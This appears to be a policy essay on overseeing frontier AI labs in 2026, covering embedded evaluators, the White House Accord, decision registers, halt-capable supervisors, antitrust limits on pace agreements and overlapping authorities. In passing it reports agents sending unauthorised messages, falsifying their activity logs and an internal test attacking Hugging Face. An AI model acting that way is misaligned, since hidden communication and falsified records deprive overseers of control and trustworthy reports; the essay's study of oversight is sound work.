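METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

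Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The projects are short, and none checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet.

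Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. If an engineer privately described a hidden incident and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential. The right is a real protection because regulators could use a published list of refusals to decide where to look.

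Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but either way, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to speak to evaluators.

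Even with generous access, so few people can check only a limited amount. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test records for similar incidents. If METR's six researchers divided those records and spent five minutes on each, the review would take them almost a full working year. They can use software to select the most suspicious records, but the public then also depends on how well the software does this.

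Evaluators who depend on a company for income may also judge it too gently. Before METR arrived, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already has a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* still questions METR's independence because METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. That tie is much weaker than a joint business, but disclosing both would help readers judge the evaluators' reports.

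None of these evaluators can order a stop, but they can refuse to sign a conclusion and, within the agreed limits, tell the public why. If the government abused its power over a company, the evaluators might be the first outsiders to see it. But a company that wanted to hide an arrangement with the government could try to keep it out of the evaluation's agreed scope.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers:

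1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure the company acts on them.

The fourth layer matters most for control because a board can overrule a chief executive. Its members also owe duties to shareholders, who may lose money if the company delays a model. Since 2024, OpenAI's board has had a safety committee with authority to delay a launch. But the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, so a committee also needs authority over training and internal use.

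The Accord gives outsiders little control. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common auditor and prescribes no method of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its November projects towards the promise of independent assessment. By December 2026, the third layer therefore existed in part at Anthropic and OpenAI. As far as public announcements show, the board committees had mostly been promised but not yet set up. The government cannot fine a company for breaking the Accord or use it to order a stop, so an abusive government gains no new legal power from it.

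### Decision registers and a supervisor who can stop work

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, rejects the comparison. He writes in his newsletter that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also doubts that the AI industry can police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

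Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same criticism in more detail. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank's goodwill for its pay. It can question the bank, then warn it, then give it orders, and its strongest measures include freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Anthropic's plan, as announced in September, had none of these features. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no AI developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

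One proposal is to begin with a decision register, which a company can start without anyone's permission. Before each important decision, the company records who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Afterwards, it adds what happened. The public sees a summary that names the person responsible. The objectors' names stay private so that junior employees can disagree safely.

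If an engineer warned that test agents were exchanging unauthorised messages and a manager let the test continue, the register would contain the warning, the manager's name and the written reason for overruling it. Something similar happened at OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a United Nations panel's finding that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A register might have forced someone to decide, under their own name, whether to continue before anyone understood the traffic, though it would not have explained the traffic to the engineers.

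The register would also list AI agents, each with a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. A separate system would record what each agent did, because OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs in July.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing a supervisor inside each company, paid from a common fund that all the developers would contribute to. The supervisor could halt a short, published list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents leave a closed test environment. The arrangement would begin as a contract and later become law, since a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract. They add that the power to halt is useless if the supervisor doesn't dare to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never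 the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Companies would also publish how long they took to build each system and how long independent reviewers took to check it. If a company regularly starts training the next system before reviewers finish checking the last one, unanswered questions accumulate. These figures don't measure the quality of a review, and a company could make them look better by asking for a shallow one.

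The register is a sensible first step because it costs little to run and reveals no technical secrets, but by itself it stops nothing. A company could also define an "important decision" so narrowly that the register misses the choices that matter. Three of the paper's four authors disclose an interest, since they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The paper also acknowledges that the supervisor has no place in the scheme once a developer publishes a model's weights, because there is no longer one company to work inside.

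A supervisor appointed under a statute could serve the government's own ends, which raises the third question again. Amodei has moved towards such a statute. In June 2026 he proposed that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw unacceptably dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Mowshowitz (2026) shows in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by December Amodei had added embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself to his principles for legislation. An agency with these powers could have stopped OpenAI's tests. It could also punish a company for criticising the president, unless the company could appeal quickly to an independent court.

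### Safety cooperation and competition law

The second step Amodei proposed in September was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of progress. He asked for a waiver from American antitrust law, which protects competition, and he had good reason to. Companies that agree to improve their models more slowly are agreeing to compete less, like a cartel, whose members usually do so to raise prices. The companies' existing models stay valuable for longer, and customers wait longer for better ones.

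The same agreement can therefore protect the public and enrich the companies. In Gan's model, a common pace makes a catastrophe much less likely, but it does so by removing the commercial reward for being faster. A court that saw only the agreement would find it hard to tell whether its members meant to protect the public, enrich themselves, or both.

American law gives little weight to good intentions in such cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. If competition endangered the public in some industry, the remedy had to come from Congress.

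A European case comes even closer to an agreement on the pace of AI. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. They and Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing the cartel, had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The Commission found that limiting technical progress in this way broke competition law, even though the companies had not fixed prices. It did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as standardizing the filler neck of the tank for the cleaning fluid.

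These cases suggest roughly where the limits lie for AI developers in the United States.

| What competitors do | Usual legal position |
|---|---|
| Each slows down by its own decision | Lawful |
| Share test methods and reports of incidents | Usually lawful, if they leave out prices and launch plans |
| Set common technical standards | Usually lawful, if the standard has a real benefit and does not unfairly exclude rivals |
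| Jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Lawful |
| Agree among themselves on a maximum pace or on launch dates | Risky without a waiver |
| Obey a speed limit that Congress has imposed | Lawful |

Existing law also allows limited exceptions to antitrust rules. In the United States, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary national defence agreement that the government has approved and officials supervise. European law can exempt an agreement that promotes technical progress if customers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. An agreement to slow AI development would fit the European exemption awkwardly because its purpose is to delay progress.

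Congress could limit an antitrust waiver to agreements on the pace of training and keep the ban on fixing prices or dividing customers. It could also publish each agreement, let it expire after a year and give smaller developers a hearing. The Manhattan Institute's proposal would also make the waiver conditional on the regular publication of open-weight models.

The American Conservative argues that Amodei's programme would create a cartel in any case, since new companies could not afford to comply with the rules. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. These arguments are a good reason to keep the largest companies from writing the rules, but a weaker reason to have no rules, because a rule that applies only above a very high level of spending or compute would not burden most new companies.

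Verification may be the harder problem. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 nuclear test ban covered only tests that other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground ones. The arms treaties of the 1970s limited missiles, which satellites could count. Nobody can measure from outside a company how fast an AI system improves its successor. Evaluators inside the company could come much closer, because they can see how much research the models are doing. An agreement on pace therefore depends on giving evaluators better access than most have at OpenAI.

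### Several authorities and the boundaries between them

Whoever captures a single supervisor controls everything it supervises. Some scholars therefore prefer polycentric governance, in which several partly independent authorities each hold some power and watch one another. Rosenbacke and colleagues want governments, investors, customers and the companies themselves each to ask who can say no. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) draws on the separation of powers and on federalism, which divides authority between a central government and its states. It treats the most advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power beside people, states and businesses, and argues that each should check the others. A court or regulator can use its institutional proposals without accepting that AI is a centre of power.

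Events in 2026 provide some evidence in favor of overlapping authorities. President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and the Accord gave his government no power to punish them, but California still sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one federal court blocked a designation while another upheld a parallel one. In both disputes, a company or government that prevailed with one authority still had to answer to another. But California sued four months after the attack, and a lawsuit can take years.

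More authorities can also mean more mistakes. Suppose three bodies can each review a training run, and each independently recognises a dangerous run 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time. With these invented figures, the overall error rates depend heavily on the rule for combining the objections.

| Who must object to stop a run | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
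|---|---|---|
| One body, with no others | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 27% |
| Any two of three | 65% | 3% |
| All three | 22% | 0.1% |

Letting any one body stop a run suits irreversible decisions, such as publishing the weights of a very dangerous model. For an ordinary update to a hosted model, which the operator can withdraw, 27% is too many safe runs to stop. All three bodies could also have to agree before a government gives a powerful model a new use, such as domestic surveillance. If each independently had a 30% chance of wrongly consenting, all three would do so less than 3% of the time. As with rival companies, this protection is weaker if one president appoints all three.

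An emergency stop can be an abuse of power, as Anthropic's customers might suspect the June order against Fable was. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a stop should expire quickly unless a different body extends it. This would let an authority acting alone prevent an immediate danger without letting it close a company it disliked.

The writer Alex Chalmers warns that decentralisation fails without a framework that sets boundaries. Three authorities with vague and overlapping duties may each assume that another has inspected a model. Two of them may give a company conflicting orders, such as keeping its records for investigators and deleting them for privacy. A company may move its work to where supervision is weakest. A strong central government can exploit the confusion by claiming every disputed power.

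Such a framework would have to state which authority decides on training, release and government use, and whose order prevails when two conflict. It would also have to set a deadline for appeals and list what no authority may order. In the United States, only Congress could set most of these rules for both the federal government and the states. The same law could also take away the states' power to act, which California used in November 2026 to sue when the federal government had not.
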